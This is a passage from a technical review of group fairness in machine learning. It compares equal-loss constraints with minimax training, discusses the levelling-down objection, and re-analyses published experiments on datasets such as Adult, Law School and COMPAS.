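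This always works under balance. Mixing in more of group 1's best model cannot raise group 1's loss, and it eventually closes the gap between the groups' losses, so some mixture has the same gap as the proposal. Group 1's loss under that mixture is no higher than under the proposal, and because the gap is the same, group 0's loss is no higher either. The argument holds for both cross-entropy and error rates.

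With skewed inputs the mixing can run out before the gap is small enough. In an example from Liang and colleagues, half of each group has a positive label, and the only input is a yes-or-no score. The score matches the label for three quarters of group 0 and two thirds of group 1. Following the score is the best rule for both groups, with error rates of 0.25 and 0.333. If the developer follows it for a share t of people and tosses a coin for the rest, the error rates are

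0.5 − t/4 for group 0 and 0.5 − t/6 for group 1

and the gap is t/12. It reaches zero only at t = 0, when the model ignores the score altogether and is wrong half the time. Every step towards parity hurts both groups, yet every step is on the frontier, because no other rule has the same gap and lower losses. Being on the frontier is therefore a weak recommendation. It means that a person who cares enough about the gap could consistently choose the model, and Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should.

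The same thing happens whenever a single model is best for both groups, as it is when group membership adds no information about the label beyond the other features. No change to the model can then lower either group's loss, so the gap can narrow only if loss rises for the group that had the lower loss.

### When the model knows the group

If group membership is an input, the developer can set each group's loss separately. Liang and colleagues prove that the worse-off group then has its lowest achievable loss at every point on the frontier. The other group's loss can be anywhere between its own minimum and the worse-off group's loss, so the developer can narrow the gap along the frontier only by raising the better-off group's loss.

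In the score example, the developer can now follow the score for all of group 1 and toss a coin for a third of group 0:

| | Group 0's error rate | Group 1's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the score for everyone | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Parity, model does not know the group | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Parity, model knows the group | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Parity adds much less loss when the decision rule can use group membership, though group 1 still gains nothing compared with following the score for everyone. Diana and colleagues point out that using protected attributes as inputs is illegal in some fields, such as credit and insurance. Where this is banned, parity may be possible only with the larger increase in loss.

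Regulators can also cause levelling down by restricting other inputs. Liang and colleagues imagine a regulator who controls the inputs and a company that then picks the most accurate model. Half of each group has a positive label, and a test score predicts the label with 100% accuracy in group 0 but only 60% in group 1. With the score, the error rates are 0 and 0.4. Without it, both are 0.5, so a regulator who cares only about the gap would ban the test. If the regulator could use group membership, it could add noise to group 0's scores until both groups had an error rate of 0.4, which is better for both than the ban.

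The ELminimizer guarantee of Khalili and colleagues relies on essentially the same balance condition. They apply it to a class of models, such as logistic regressions, while Liang and colleagues apply it to the inputs and allow any model. The guarantee therefore covers the cases where no model in the class can improve on the best equal-loss model for one group without doing worse for the other. For a flexible model that takes group membership as an input, the condition holds only if the two groups' lowest achievable losses are equal, which will be rare.

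### Minimax models do at least as well for every group

Martinez and colleagues and Diana and colleagues both state that no group does better under an equal-loss model than under a minimax model from the same class, and the proof is short. Let M be the smallest worst-group loss that any model in the class achieves, and let h* be a model that achieves it. Let h be a model that gives every group the same loss c. The worst group loss under h is c, so c cannot be below M. Under h*, no group's loss is above M. Therefore

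L_a(h*) ≤ M ≤ c = L_a(h) for every group a

The proof does not require convexity and holds for any loss and any number of groups. It also extends to approximate parity. If a model's group losses are all within γ of each other, its highest group loss is at least M, the minimax model's highest group loss, so its lowest is at least M − γ. Such a model can improve on the minimax model by at most γ for any group.

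Martinez and colleagues add a partial converse. A model is efficient if no other model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. An efficient model with equal losses must also be minimax (have the lowest possible worst-group loss), because a model with a lower worst-group loss would be better for every group. An equal-loss model that is not minimax therefore makes some group worse off without benefiting any other.

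The comparison is with parity, and a minimax model can still give the better-off group a higher loss than ordinary training would. In the crude Adult model, for example, minimax training raises women's cross-entropy by 0.052 to lower men's by 0.011.

With two groups, shrinking the gap among efficient models and lowering the worst loss amount to the same thing, provided the developer can mix models. An efficient model can lower the higher loss only by raising the lower one, so the two losses move towards each other. With three or more groups, this breaks down:

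| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Model B halves the largest gap, but the worst-off group's loss rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Model A does not dominate Model B, because group 1 has a lower loss under B. A developer who compares only gaps would pick B and could call it the fairer model, even though it gives worse predictions to the group with the highest loss, which is the one that needed help.

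### Testing a model's place on the frontier

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to estimate the feasible set from a sample when decisions are yes or no. The set is convex, so it is fully described by the most extreme value it reaches in each direction, where a direction is a pair of weights on the two group losses. For each pair of weights, Liu and Molinari estimate the expected loss of each decision for people with given features, pick the best decision under those weights, and average the result over the sample. Repeating this for all weights traces the set's boundary.

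The test for a particular model uses the region of loss pairs that would improve on it, with no higher loss for either group and no larger gap. If the model is on the frontier, a straight line can separate this region from the feasible set; otherwise the two overlap. The test rejects the hypothesis that the model is on the frontier if the estimated sets are further from separable than chance could explain.

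A rejection could matter in court. Under American discrimination law, an employer can defend a hiring process with unequal effects as a business necessity, and the challenger can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the business equally well. Liu and Molinari define such an alternative as a model that is at least as accurate for both groups and has a smaller gap, so a levelled-down model never qualifies, however small its gap.

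Another of their tests checks whether the inputs are strictly balanced, with the null hypothesis that they are not. If the test rejects this hypothesis, banning group membership as an input would be a mistake for anyone with the kind of preferences described above. They also estimate how far a model is from the point on the frontier with the smallest gap.

A model can pass these tests without being on the frontier, and could easily do so when one group has few people. The theory assumes a bounded loss, so it does not cover ordinary cross-entropy. It also assumes smoothly distributed features, so Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to discrete features.

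### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long objected to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters, because it favours making some people worse off even if nobody gains. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives the example of ten people who each need five units of food to survive, when there are only forty units. If they share the food equally, each gets four units and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

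*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to fairness criteria. Its example is an imagined system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first relabel Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. At some point further relabelling causes too many false alarms, but a gap remains. The developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which leaves more white patients undiagnosed and makes no Black patient better off.

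Developers can do this without noticing. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that a developer who equalises recall (the true positive rate) while maximising accuracy will usually change the least certain predictions in both groups, because those changes reduce accuracy the least. Loss parity makes this less likely. When the groups have equal losses, each group's loss equals the average, so minimising the average makes every group's loss as low as parity and the class of models allow. The only degradation left is what parity itself requires, which can be large when inputs are skewed. Readers can't see this degradation if a paper reports only the gap between groups, which Mittelstadt and colleagues say is the usual practice.

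They argue that levelling down can do social harm too. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure left Black and white residents equally without city pools, but it also made clear that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. Outside prediction, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta could meet the metrics in a legal settlement by showing fewer people ads for opportunities.

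As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require, for example, that recall reach a set minimum in every group. This is bounded group loss applied to a rate instead of a loss. These constraints typically reduce accuracy more than ordinary parity does when both leave the same gap between groups.

In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023), Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues write four theories of justice as formulas for the benefit each group receives. If the benefit is lower loss, the theories correspond to familiar training goals. The last column of the table shows which is better under each theory, error rates of 0.25 for one group and 0.333 for the other, or 0.333 for both.

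| Theory | Goal for group losses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Equal losses | The equal model |
| Maximin | The lowest possible worst loss | Indifferent |
| Prioritarian | The lowest weighted sum, with extra weight on the worse-off group | The unequal model |
| Sufficientarian | Every loss below a ceiling | Indifferent |

Only the egalitarian goal gives a reason to raise group 0's error rate. Someone who defends strict loss parity over minimax training on skewed inputs must therefore argue for equality specifically, not just show that the worse-off group deserves better predictions.

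This objection is weak because it treats a higher loss as a harm. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that minimax fairness makes the same assumption. But lowering a group's scores from 1 to 0.79 raises its cross-entropy without changing any decision made at a threshold of 0.5. Some mistakes even benefit the person, such as a loan to someone whose score is too high. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves stress that the harm of an error depends on how the system is used. When police search a crowd with face recognition, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but when someone has to use it to prove compliance with a visa, the danger is a missed match. The minimax proof shows that parity can raise one group's loss without lowering another's, and whether this also hurts people depends on what the loss measures.

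### Is equality valuable in itself?

One reply is to accept that the equal outcome produced by levelling down is better in one respect. Few philosophers think that only equality matters, but many are pluralists who value both equality and welfare. A pluralist can regard a levelled-down model as fairer and still reject it overall.

Liang and colleagues cite a money-sharing experiment by Fisman and colleagues in which 31% of subjects had preferences that could favour a more equal split even when it left everyone with less. It is unclear whether those subjects would also favour more equal accuracy in cancer diagnosis if it made diagnoses less accurate for everyone.

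The weight λ in an absolute gap penalty quantifies the pluralist's view. If the model can use group membership, raising the better-off group's loss is worthwhile only when λ exceeds that group's share of the population. If the share is 90%, a unit of gap must matter more than 0.9 units of average loss. This reply supports equality itself, but only for people who give the gap that much weight.

Hertweck and colleagues defend group comparisons on different grounds. Any real system makes mistakes, and they see parity criteria as tests of whether the mistakes fall systematically on one group. If every student in a class deserves a B and a teacher gives all the students in one small group a C, the grades may look nearly equal overall, and only comparing the groups reveals the bias. A loss gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not justify closing the gap by any available means,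 since one group's outcomes can also be harder to predict. Hertweck and colleagues accept that enforcing equality risks levelling down.

They also object to applying maximin to groups because averages can hide the worst-off individuals. Suppose 5% of one group have a loss of 2.0 and the rest about 0.1, while everyone in another group has a loss of 0.3. The group averages are about 0.2 and 0.3, so minimax training would favour the second group and could neglect the people with the worst predictions, who are in the first. Loss parity compares the same averages, so the objection applies equally to it.

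Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down where it removes an unjustified advantage in competition for something scarce. Many American colleges have spent far more on men's sports than on women's and could not afford to raise women's funding to the same level, so equal funding requires cuts to men's sports. Money taken from one team can go to another, but making cancer predictions less accurate for men frees up nothing that women need. The argument fits decisions about who gets jobs or loans, which demographic parity addresses more directly than loss parity does.

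### Does parity lead to better data?

Levelling down may also be a useful temporary tactic. When same-sex couples were seeking the right to marry, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the question. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model's performance for the better-served group, which is often the largest group of customers, to give the company a commercial reason to improve the model for everyone else.

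To measure that incentive, suppose a flexible model uses group membership as an input, the worse-off group is 5% of customers, and better data would cut that group's lowest achievable loss by 0.01. Without a fairness constraint, the average loss falls by 0.0005. Under strict parity, every group's loss equals the worse-off group's. As long as that group remains the worse off, the average therefore falls by the full 0.01, which makes the data 20 times as valuable to the company.

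A ceiling on each group's loss can also force improvement, by blocking the model's release until every group is below it. The extra incentive disappears once the model meets the ceiling, whereas under parity it lasts until the groups' lowest achievable losses are equal. This is an advantage of parity over both a ceiling and minimax training. In the meantime, however, parity gives the better-served group worse predictions, and the company may prefer to abandon the model.

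The tactic also works only if better data exist. Baumann and colleagues warn that social inequalities persist even in better data, so collecting more may not make equality possible without making some group worse off. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that more book reviews could close the gap in predicted ratings, but that more rows in the Adult dataset would leave much of the gap between men and women. If new data cannot help, the temporary sacrifice becomes permanent. The tactic is meant to lower the worse-off group's loss, and it requires equality only to create pressure to do so.

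*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that rules out levelling down by combining equality with a baseline each group must reach. If the baseline is each group's loss under the current model, a developer may narrow the gap only by lowering a group's loss. When that isn't possible, the gap remains, and its size measures the disparity left for better data to reduce.

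### Users who leave

Zhang and colleagues proposed equalized loss to stop the loop in which a poorly served group shrinks and is then served even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) addressed the same kind of loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* by training for the worst case over all populations close to the observed one. This limits a minority group's loss even if the developer does not know who belongs to that group. The method is close to minimax training and does not require equal losses.

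The loop occurs because ordinary training weights each group by its size. Equal-loss training breaks it by keeping the groups' losses equal whatever their sizes. Minimax training also breaks it, because it minimises the worst group's loss however small that group is. The minimax proof shows that no group's loss is higher under the minimax model than under an equal-loss model. If people are more likely to stay when their own group's loss is lower, and the same number of newcomers arrive under either model, the minimax model therefore keeps at least as many people from every group.

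For example, suppose 100 people join from each group every month, and the share who leave equals the group's error rate. Each group then settles at 100 divided by its error rate. In the score example:

| | Users in group 0 | Users in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 400 | 300 |
| Parity, model knows the group | 300 | 300 |
| Parity, model does not know the group | 200 | 200 |

In this case, equal loss makes the groups the same size by driving people away. A service that wants its users to reflect the mix of newcomers might value that, but one that wants to retain the people it currently serves badly would not. The conflict disappears when the inputs are balanced, because the best equal-loss model is then also the minimax model, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group.

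Equality would matter more if people left because others were getting better service. Someone might tolerate a speech recogniser that makes mistakes with everyone but abandon one that makes mistakes mainly with their own accent. The proof doesn't cover that case, because retention would then depend on the gap between groups as well as on each group's own loss. Whether real users respond to the gap has to be tested empirically, and the answer probably differs between services.

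## Experiments that enforce equal loss on tabular data

If a model has access to each person's group, equalising loss need only raise the loss of the group with lower loss, and by no more than the original gap. In several experiments, enforcing equal loss has raised loss by far more than this, and for both groups. Much of the excess arose because the training methods failed to find the best equal-loss model, so it is weak evidence against the constraint itself.

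### Law School grades and Adult incomes by race

Khalili and colleagues ran the most direct test, enforcing loss parity between Black and white people on two datasets with a tolerance γ of 0 or 0.1. On Law School, they predicted the first-year grades of 18,285 white and 1,282 Black students from an entrance exam score and earlier grades, using linear regression and squared loss. On Adult, they predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000, using logistic regression and cross-entropy. They used five random splits, each with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. Each cell gives the average test loss, followed by the average gap.

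| Method | Law School, γ = 0 | Law School, γ = 0.1 | Adult, γ = 0 | Adult, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty | 0.925, 0.162 | 0.933, 0.144 | 0.559, 0.009 | 0.540, 0.089 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.909, 0.269 | 0.867, 0.259 | 0.347, 0.082 | 0.344, 0.108 |
| FairBatch | 0.812, 0.286 | 0.861, 0.271 | 1.572, 0.619 | 1.212, 0.382 |
| ELminimizer | 0.919, 0.070 | 0.856, 0.135 | 0.352, 0.034 | 0.344, 0.111 |
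| ELminimizer's faster variant | 0.952, 0.093 | 0.898, 0.144 | 0.352, 0.028 | 0.338, 0.107 |

On the Law School dataset, ELminimizer came closest to parity, and its gap of 0.070 may be mostly noise because each test set contains only about 385 Black students. If prediction errors roughly follow a bell curve, a model with exactly equal losses in the population would still show an average test gap of about 0.05. FairBatch's gap had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the five splits, so it reached parity on some splits but had large gaps on others.

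Khalili and colleagues repeated the Law School test with a small neural network. ELminimizer, which adjusted only the output layer, did about as well as before, with a loss of 0.912 and a gap of 0.076 at γ = 0. Linear relaxation did much worse. Its gap grew from 0.269 to 0.654, apparently because the network equalised the groups' average signed errors but not their squared errors.

The results do not include an unconstrained model, each group's loss, or the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds. But readers can calculate the group losses from the overall loss, the loss gap and the group sizes if they know which group has the higher loss.

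On Adult, that is normally the white group. In the experiments of Martinez and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression had group losses that work out at 0.346 for white people and 0.242 for everyone else, a gap of about 0.105. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore asks for almost no change, and ELminimizer's results at that tolerance imply losses of 0.356 for white people and 0.245 for Black people. At γ = 0, the losses depend on which group ended up worse off in the test data:

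| | White people's loss | Black people's loss |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | 0.356 | 0.245 |
| γ = 0, if white people are still worse off | 0.355 | 0.322 |
| γ = 0, if Black people are now worse off | 0.348 | 0.382 |

Either way, tightening the tolerance raised Black people's loss by at least 0.077 and lowered white people's by at most 0.008. This is levelling down, and it harmed the group most people would want a fairness constraint to protect. The harm is hard to see in the overall loss, which rose by only 0.008 because Black people make up 11% of the data.

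The Law School results look similar. If Black students had the higher loss at both tolerances, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0 left their loss at about 0.98 and raised white students' loss from 0.85 to 0.91. If white students had the higher loss at both, the change raised both groups' losses. Black students' loss could have fallen only if the group with the higher loss differed between the two tolerances, which is possible because the test data include so few Black students.

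### Why the gap penalty did so badly on Adult

The gap penalty achieved the smallest gap on Adult, 0.009, but with a cross-entropy of 0.559. A model that uses no inputs and predicts the overall base rate, about 0.246, for everyone has a cross-entropy of about 0.557, so the penalised logistic regression, with about 110 inputs, was no better on average.

Poor optimisation caused most of this loss. At γ = 0.1, the penalty method had a loss of 0.540 and a gap of 0.089. The model that ELminimizer found at γ = 0 had a lower loss (0.352) and a smaller gap (0.034). Its gap is within the tolerance of 0.1, so it would incur no penalty and would score better on the penalty method's objective than the solution that method found.

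We can also estimate how much parity itself had to increase the loss. Race is among the dataset's features, and changing the model's coefficient on race can alter Black people's predictions without affecting anyone else's. A developer could therefore take ELminimizer's model at γ = 0.1 and worsen Black people's predictions until their loss matched white people's 0.356, which would make the overall loss 0.356 too. The lowest loss in the Adult results is 0.338, so parity accounts for at most 0.018 of the penalty method's excess of 0.221, and optimisation failure accounts for the other nine tenths.

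The likely cause is the repeated doubling of the penalty weight, which had reached about 100 after 1,000 steps. An untrained model gives everyone a probability near 0.5, so the two groups' losses are almost equal. The model usually can't improve without letting a gap open, and a rapidly growing penalty discourages that. Khalili and colleagues used this one schedule throughout, with a single learning rate for the linear models, so their results do not rule out that a well-tuned gap penalty could work.

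FairBatch's failure on Adult was more extreme. Its loss averaged 1.572, more than twice that of a coin toss, with a standard deviation of 0.81. At worst, FairBatch should train the model on only one group, so a loss this high suggests that training did not converge.

Small differences between the other methods mean little. At γ = 0.1, for example, the faster variant had a lower loss than ELminimizer and a slightly smaller gap, although ELminimizer is supposed to find the optimum. The losses differed by 0.006, which is less than the 0.01 precision of ELminimizer's search.

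### Equal errors against minimax training

Diana and colleagues compared equal error rates with minimax training on 4,904 people from COMPAS, enforcing each goal for race and sex at the same time. Group error rates ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 under minimax training and from 0.38 to 0.39 under the equal-error method, so every group had a higher error rate when the rates were equalised.

The two methods cannot use the same range of classifiers. The equal-error method, a version of the reductions approach, produces negative weights, so it needed a paired regression classifier. This classifier fits a separate linear regression to predict the loss from each of the two possible decisions, then chooses the decision with the lower predicted loss. Minimax training could have used logistic regression, but Diana and colleagues used the paired classifier for both methods for a more direct comparison.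 The choice of classifier therefore does not explain the difference. However, the error rates were measured on the training data, so they may be too low for new defendants.

Equalising the errors did not require a model that was worse for every group, although Diana and colleagues say it did. Their explanation may be true of the models their equal-error method could find. But by their own recipe, one can start from the minimax model and randomly change correct decisions in the better-served groups until every group has an error rate of 0.325. This works even though each person belongs to both a race group and a sex group, because the total number of extra mistakes is the same whether one counts by race or by sex. Parity therefore had to raise the best-served group's error rate by about 0.03. The further increase of about 0.06 for every group came from the equal-error method.

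A second test on COMPAS supports this reading. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) used *OxonFair*, a toolkit that enforces fairness by setting a separate decision threshold for each group, to narrow accuracy gaps between Black, white and other defendants. A second classifier inferred each defendant's race. The average gap fell from 1.3 to 0.6 percentage points, and overall accuracy went from 66.1% to 66.6%. Both changes are too small to distinguish from chance, since the test data include only 350 people in the "other" group. But parity clearly did not require a large loss of overall accuracy here, because the groups were about equally hard to predict.

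Diana and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, using linear regression to predict hourly bike rentals in Seoul with the four seasons as groups. The equal-error method's weights happened to stay positive, so both methods could solve their problems properly. The only difference was that equalising errors raised the loss for winter and autumn to the minimax level without reducing it for spring or summer, as the minimax proof implies.

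Martinez and colleagues tried to equalise accuracy on Adult by adjusting a trained model's decisions separately for each group. They started from a minimax logistic regression:

| | Women, not white | Men, not white | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 95% | 85% | 91% | 81% |
| Accuracy after | 79% | 75% | 78% | 74% |

The adjustment lowered accuracy for every group and still left an average gap of 5.5 points between the best and worst groups. Overall accuracy fell to about 76%, while always predicting a low income is right about 75% of the time. Again, the method reduced accuracy more than parity required, because lowering accuracy for the other three groups to 81% would have closed the gap without reducing it for white men.

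### Small gains on Adult and German Credit

Martinez and colleagues were mainly interested in minimax training, which they compared with ordinary training on Adult and German Credit. These are their results for logistic regression, averaged over five splits:

| | Women's cross-entropy | Men's cross-entropy | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.204 | 0.411 | 92.3% | 80.5% |
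| Adult, minimax | 0.204 | 0.395 | 91.9% | 81.0% |
| German Credit, ordinary | 0.607 | 0.559 | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| German Credit, minimax | 0.565 | 0.544 | 72.5% | 71.6% |

Minimax training appears to have lowered men's loss on Adult without raising women's. That would give it a lower average loss than ordinary training, which is designed to minimise that average. On the training data this cannot happen if both methods reach their optimum, so the improvement must come from chance or from details of the fitting.

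Another experiment in the same paper suggests chance as the explanation. When Martinez and colleagues split Adult into four groups by sex and ethnicity, ordinary logistic regression had losses that work out at 0.192 for women and 0.398 for men. The loss for men is almost the same as the minimax result in the table, and the loss for women is lower. In this experiment, minimax training lowered the loss of the worst-off group, white men, from 0.408 to 0.404, but raised that of white women from 0.204 to 0.218 and that of other women from 0.140 to 0.153. The average gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 0.268 to 0.251, mostly because predictions got worse for the best-served group.

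Comparing methods by their loss gaps can also be misleading. A competing method by Kamishima and colleagues had losses of 0.189 for women and 0.395 for men. It matched the minimax logistic regression for men and did better for women, yet its gap was wider, at 0.206 compared with 0.190.

On German Credit, minimax training lowered both groups' losses and cut the average loss gap from 0.127 to 0.048, but the dataset is too small to conclude much from this. Each test set contains 200 people, of whom about 60 are recorded as women, and the sex variable is unreliable. Even if a model were equally accurate for both sexes, random variation would produce an average accuracy gap of 5 to 6 points. The seven methods compared had gaps of 4.4 to 8.8 points. The models were also barely useful. Approving everyone would be correct 70% of the time, and assigning everyone a probability of 0.7 would give a cross-entropy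 of 0.611, about the same as ordinary logistic regression had for women.

### When minimax and ordinary training coincide

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason to expect small differences. In *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, they proved that ordinary and minimax training have the same worst-group performance if the model is flexible enough and a person's group can be worked out from the features. Such a model can give each group its own best predictions, so the weight each group has in training makes no difference. Any remaining gap can then be closed only by raising the loss of the better-off group.

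Delaney and colleagues report that this is what usually happens with boosted trees, random forests and deep networks. The exception is when the groups include the true label, such as women who earn more than $50,000. A model cannot work out that group from the features, because doing so would mean predicting the label perfectly. On Adult, they compared the methods by the lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and label:

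| Boosted trees on Adult, test data | Lowest accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| OxonFair thresholds | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Minimax training made a large difference here but lowered overall accuracy by 2.5 points. Changing the decision thresholds of an ordinary model did slightly better on both measures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting "yes" more often, which does not require a model with better information about anyone.

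Martinez and colleagues found an even larger effect when predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. An ordinary network predicted the outcome correctly for 89.5% of all patients but only 19.0% of the worst-served group, because it rarely predicted death. Minimax training raised the lowest group accuracy to 72.6% and reduced overall accuracy to 76.2%. Because the groups are defined partly by the outcome, these results are closer to equalised odds than to equal loss between demographic groups.

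The largest test with purely demographic groups used health records. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied five prediction tasks, including deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. The largest of their three databases covered 212,140 patients, and they defined groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on everyone with four alternatives:

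- a separate model for each group
- equal numbers from each group in every training batch
- ordinary training, but choosing the version of the model with the best worst-group result
- several forms of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst-performing group and is closely related to minimax training

With few exceptions, no alternative did better than ordinary training for any group on loss, calibration or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. In predicting deaths in the largest database, balanced batches improved calibration for Black patients, and separate models improved it for patients under 45. When the groups were age bands, robust training tended to make predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

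A few exceptions are to be expected by chance. With 13 groups and three measures, there are 39 comparisons between each alternative and ordinary training on a single task. At 95% confidence, about two of them would look significant even if there were no real differences.

Pfohl and colleagues also found that group losses mostly followed base rates, in this case death rates of 0.7% for patients aged 18 to 29 and 4.1% for those aged 75 to 89. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient would give a loss of 0.041 for the younger group and 0.171 for the older one. They tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss before comparing groups. Of the robust methods they tested on age bands, this one did the least damage, but it did not beat ordinary training. They concluded that better results for particular groups may require more data or less noisy prediction problems.

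Some newer tests are more favourable to minimax training. *M²FGB* applied it to boosted trees on German Credit, COMPAS, ACSIncome and data from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam. Training on a smooth substitute for the worst group's result also improved the actual result. This is consistent with the theorem of Singh and colleagues, whose conditions can fail when the features do not reveal a person's group. Limited data can also matter, because even a flexible model then falls short of each group's best predictions.

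*A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) varied a parameter that sets training anywhere between ordinary and minimax. On the Adult dataset, raising it narrowed the accuracy gap but widened the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared its new method with minimax training, ordinary uniform sampling, balanced sampling and fitting to a single group. The new method and minimax training had lower unfairness than uniform sampling and single-group fitting on all six measures, one of which was the variance between groups. However, levelling down can also lower the variance, so a lower variance does not show that any group received better predictions.

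### What five splits and one set of settings can establish

Khalili and colleagues and Martinez and colleagues both report standard deviations over five random splits. These show how much a result depends on the split, but they understate how much it would change with a new sample from the same population, because every split reuses the same people. Each test set holds 30% of the data, so about 30% of the people in one test set also appear in any other. If a dataset by chance contains unusually predictable Black borrowers or law students, all five splits will reflect that.

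Five splits are enough to detect the largest effects. On Adult, the penalty method's loss was 0.207 higher than ELminimizer's, about 20 times its own standard deviation, so the difference is real for those settings. Five splits are too few to rank methods whose losses differ by 0.01, or to tell whether the true gap between a large group and a group of a few hundred people is zero when the measured gap is 0.07.

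More splits do not solve the separate problem of choosing settings. A developer who tries many penalty weights and reports the best one will make the penalty look better than it is, unless they choose the weight on data outside the test set, while trying only a single schedule may make the penalty look much worse. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* points out that increasing the weight on the worse-off group shrinks the gap only until the losses are equal, and that further weight can open a new gap in the other direction.

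Diana and colleagues' method takes the minimax model and raises the lower group losses until they all match the highest. It would be a useful benchmark for these experiments, because a method that reaches parity at a higher loss has failed to find the optimum.

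## Experiments that compare the criteria on the same datasets

Few experiments have enforced equal loss and then measured the other fairness gaps. Most enforce demographic parity or equalised odds, and only some of those also measure the gap in error rates. The most useful exception is by Zhao and colleagues, who measured all three gaps on two datasets.

### Five versions of one network

Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural network in five ways on Adult (grouped by sex) and COMPAS (grouped by race). Four versions add an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's group from the first network's internal representation. The first network is trained to predict the label while making the adversary's predictions fail, and a weight λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts.

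| Version | Adversaries | Prediction loss | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDebias | None | Cross-entropy | Accuracy only |
| Fair | One, for everyone | Cross-entropy | Demographic parity |
| LAFTR | One, scored separately for each true label | Cross-entropy | Equalised odds |
| CFair-EO | Two, one for each true label | Cross-entropy | Equalised odds |
| CFair | Two, one for each true label | Cross-entropy, with equal total weight on positives and negatives | Equalised odds and error parity |

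The Adult experiments used 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. Every version except CFair had an error gap of around 0.12. Fair reduced the selection gap the most. LAFTR, CFair-EO and CFair all reached a small equalised-odds gap and also reduced the selection gap, but LAFTR and CFair-EO left the error gap about the same as under ordinary training. CFair nearly closed the error gap at λ = 1,000, the highest value tried, but its joint error (the sum of the two groups' error rates) rose considerably.

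The result for Fair matches the earlier experiment by Zhao and Gordon, where training for demographic parity removed most of the selection gap on Adult but almost none of the error gap.

Equalised odds did not help, which is more surprising. Under exact equalised odds, the error gap is the base-rate difference times the difference between the false negative and false positive rates. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), the results for ordinary networks on Adult imply a false negative rate of about 0.41 and a false positive rate of about 0.06. If both sexes had those rates, the error gap would be 0.197 × 0.35, or about 0.07. A gap of 0.12 would require the two rates to differ by 0.61. So LAFTR and CFair-EO must either have missed more high earners than an ordinary network does or have left some of the equalised-odds gap.

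### What closing the gap on Adult cost

CFair and CFair-EO differ only in how they weight the labels, so the weights explain why CFair closed the gap and CFair-EO did not. About a quarter of the people in the Adult dataset are high earners. Giving the two labels equal total weight makes each high earner count as much as about three low earners, so the network predicts high income more often. This lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate until they are similar, which is the condition for equalised odds and error parity to hold at the same time.

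The published text does not give CFair's error rate for each sex, but the change in joint error shows that predictions on Adult became less accurate for women, who had the lower error rate. If a gap of 0.12 closes and the joint error does not fall, the lower error rate must rise by at least 0.06.

A rough estimate suggests a larger rise. Suppose the scores of high and low earners follow bell curves of equal width, the same for both sexes, and match the error rates of Han and colleagues' networks. The false positive and false negative rates then meet at about 0.19, which becomes the error rate for both sexes. In Zhao and Gordon's unconstrained network, the error rates work out at 0.080 for women and 0.195 for men. On these figures, the result is effectively levelling down, because women's error rate more than doubles while men's falls by about one point.

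On COMPAS, CFair reduced all three gaps. Every fair version lost accuracy as λ rose, but CFair lost the least. CFair-EO did slightly worse on both fairness and joint error. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the dataset, which seems right because 46.7% of defendants have a positive label, so equal weights hardly change the training problem.

But COMPAS was also an easier test. The base rates differ by 0.129 instead of 0.197, so there was a smaller gap to close, and λ went up to only 10. The smaller drop in performance is no evidence that error parity generally reduces performance only slightly on balanced data.

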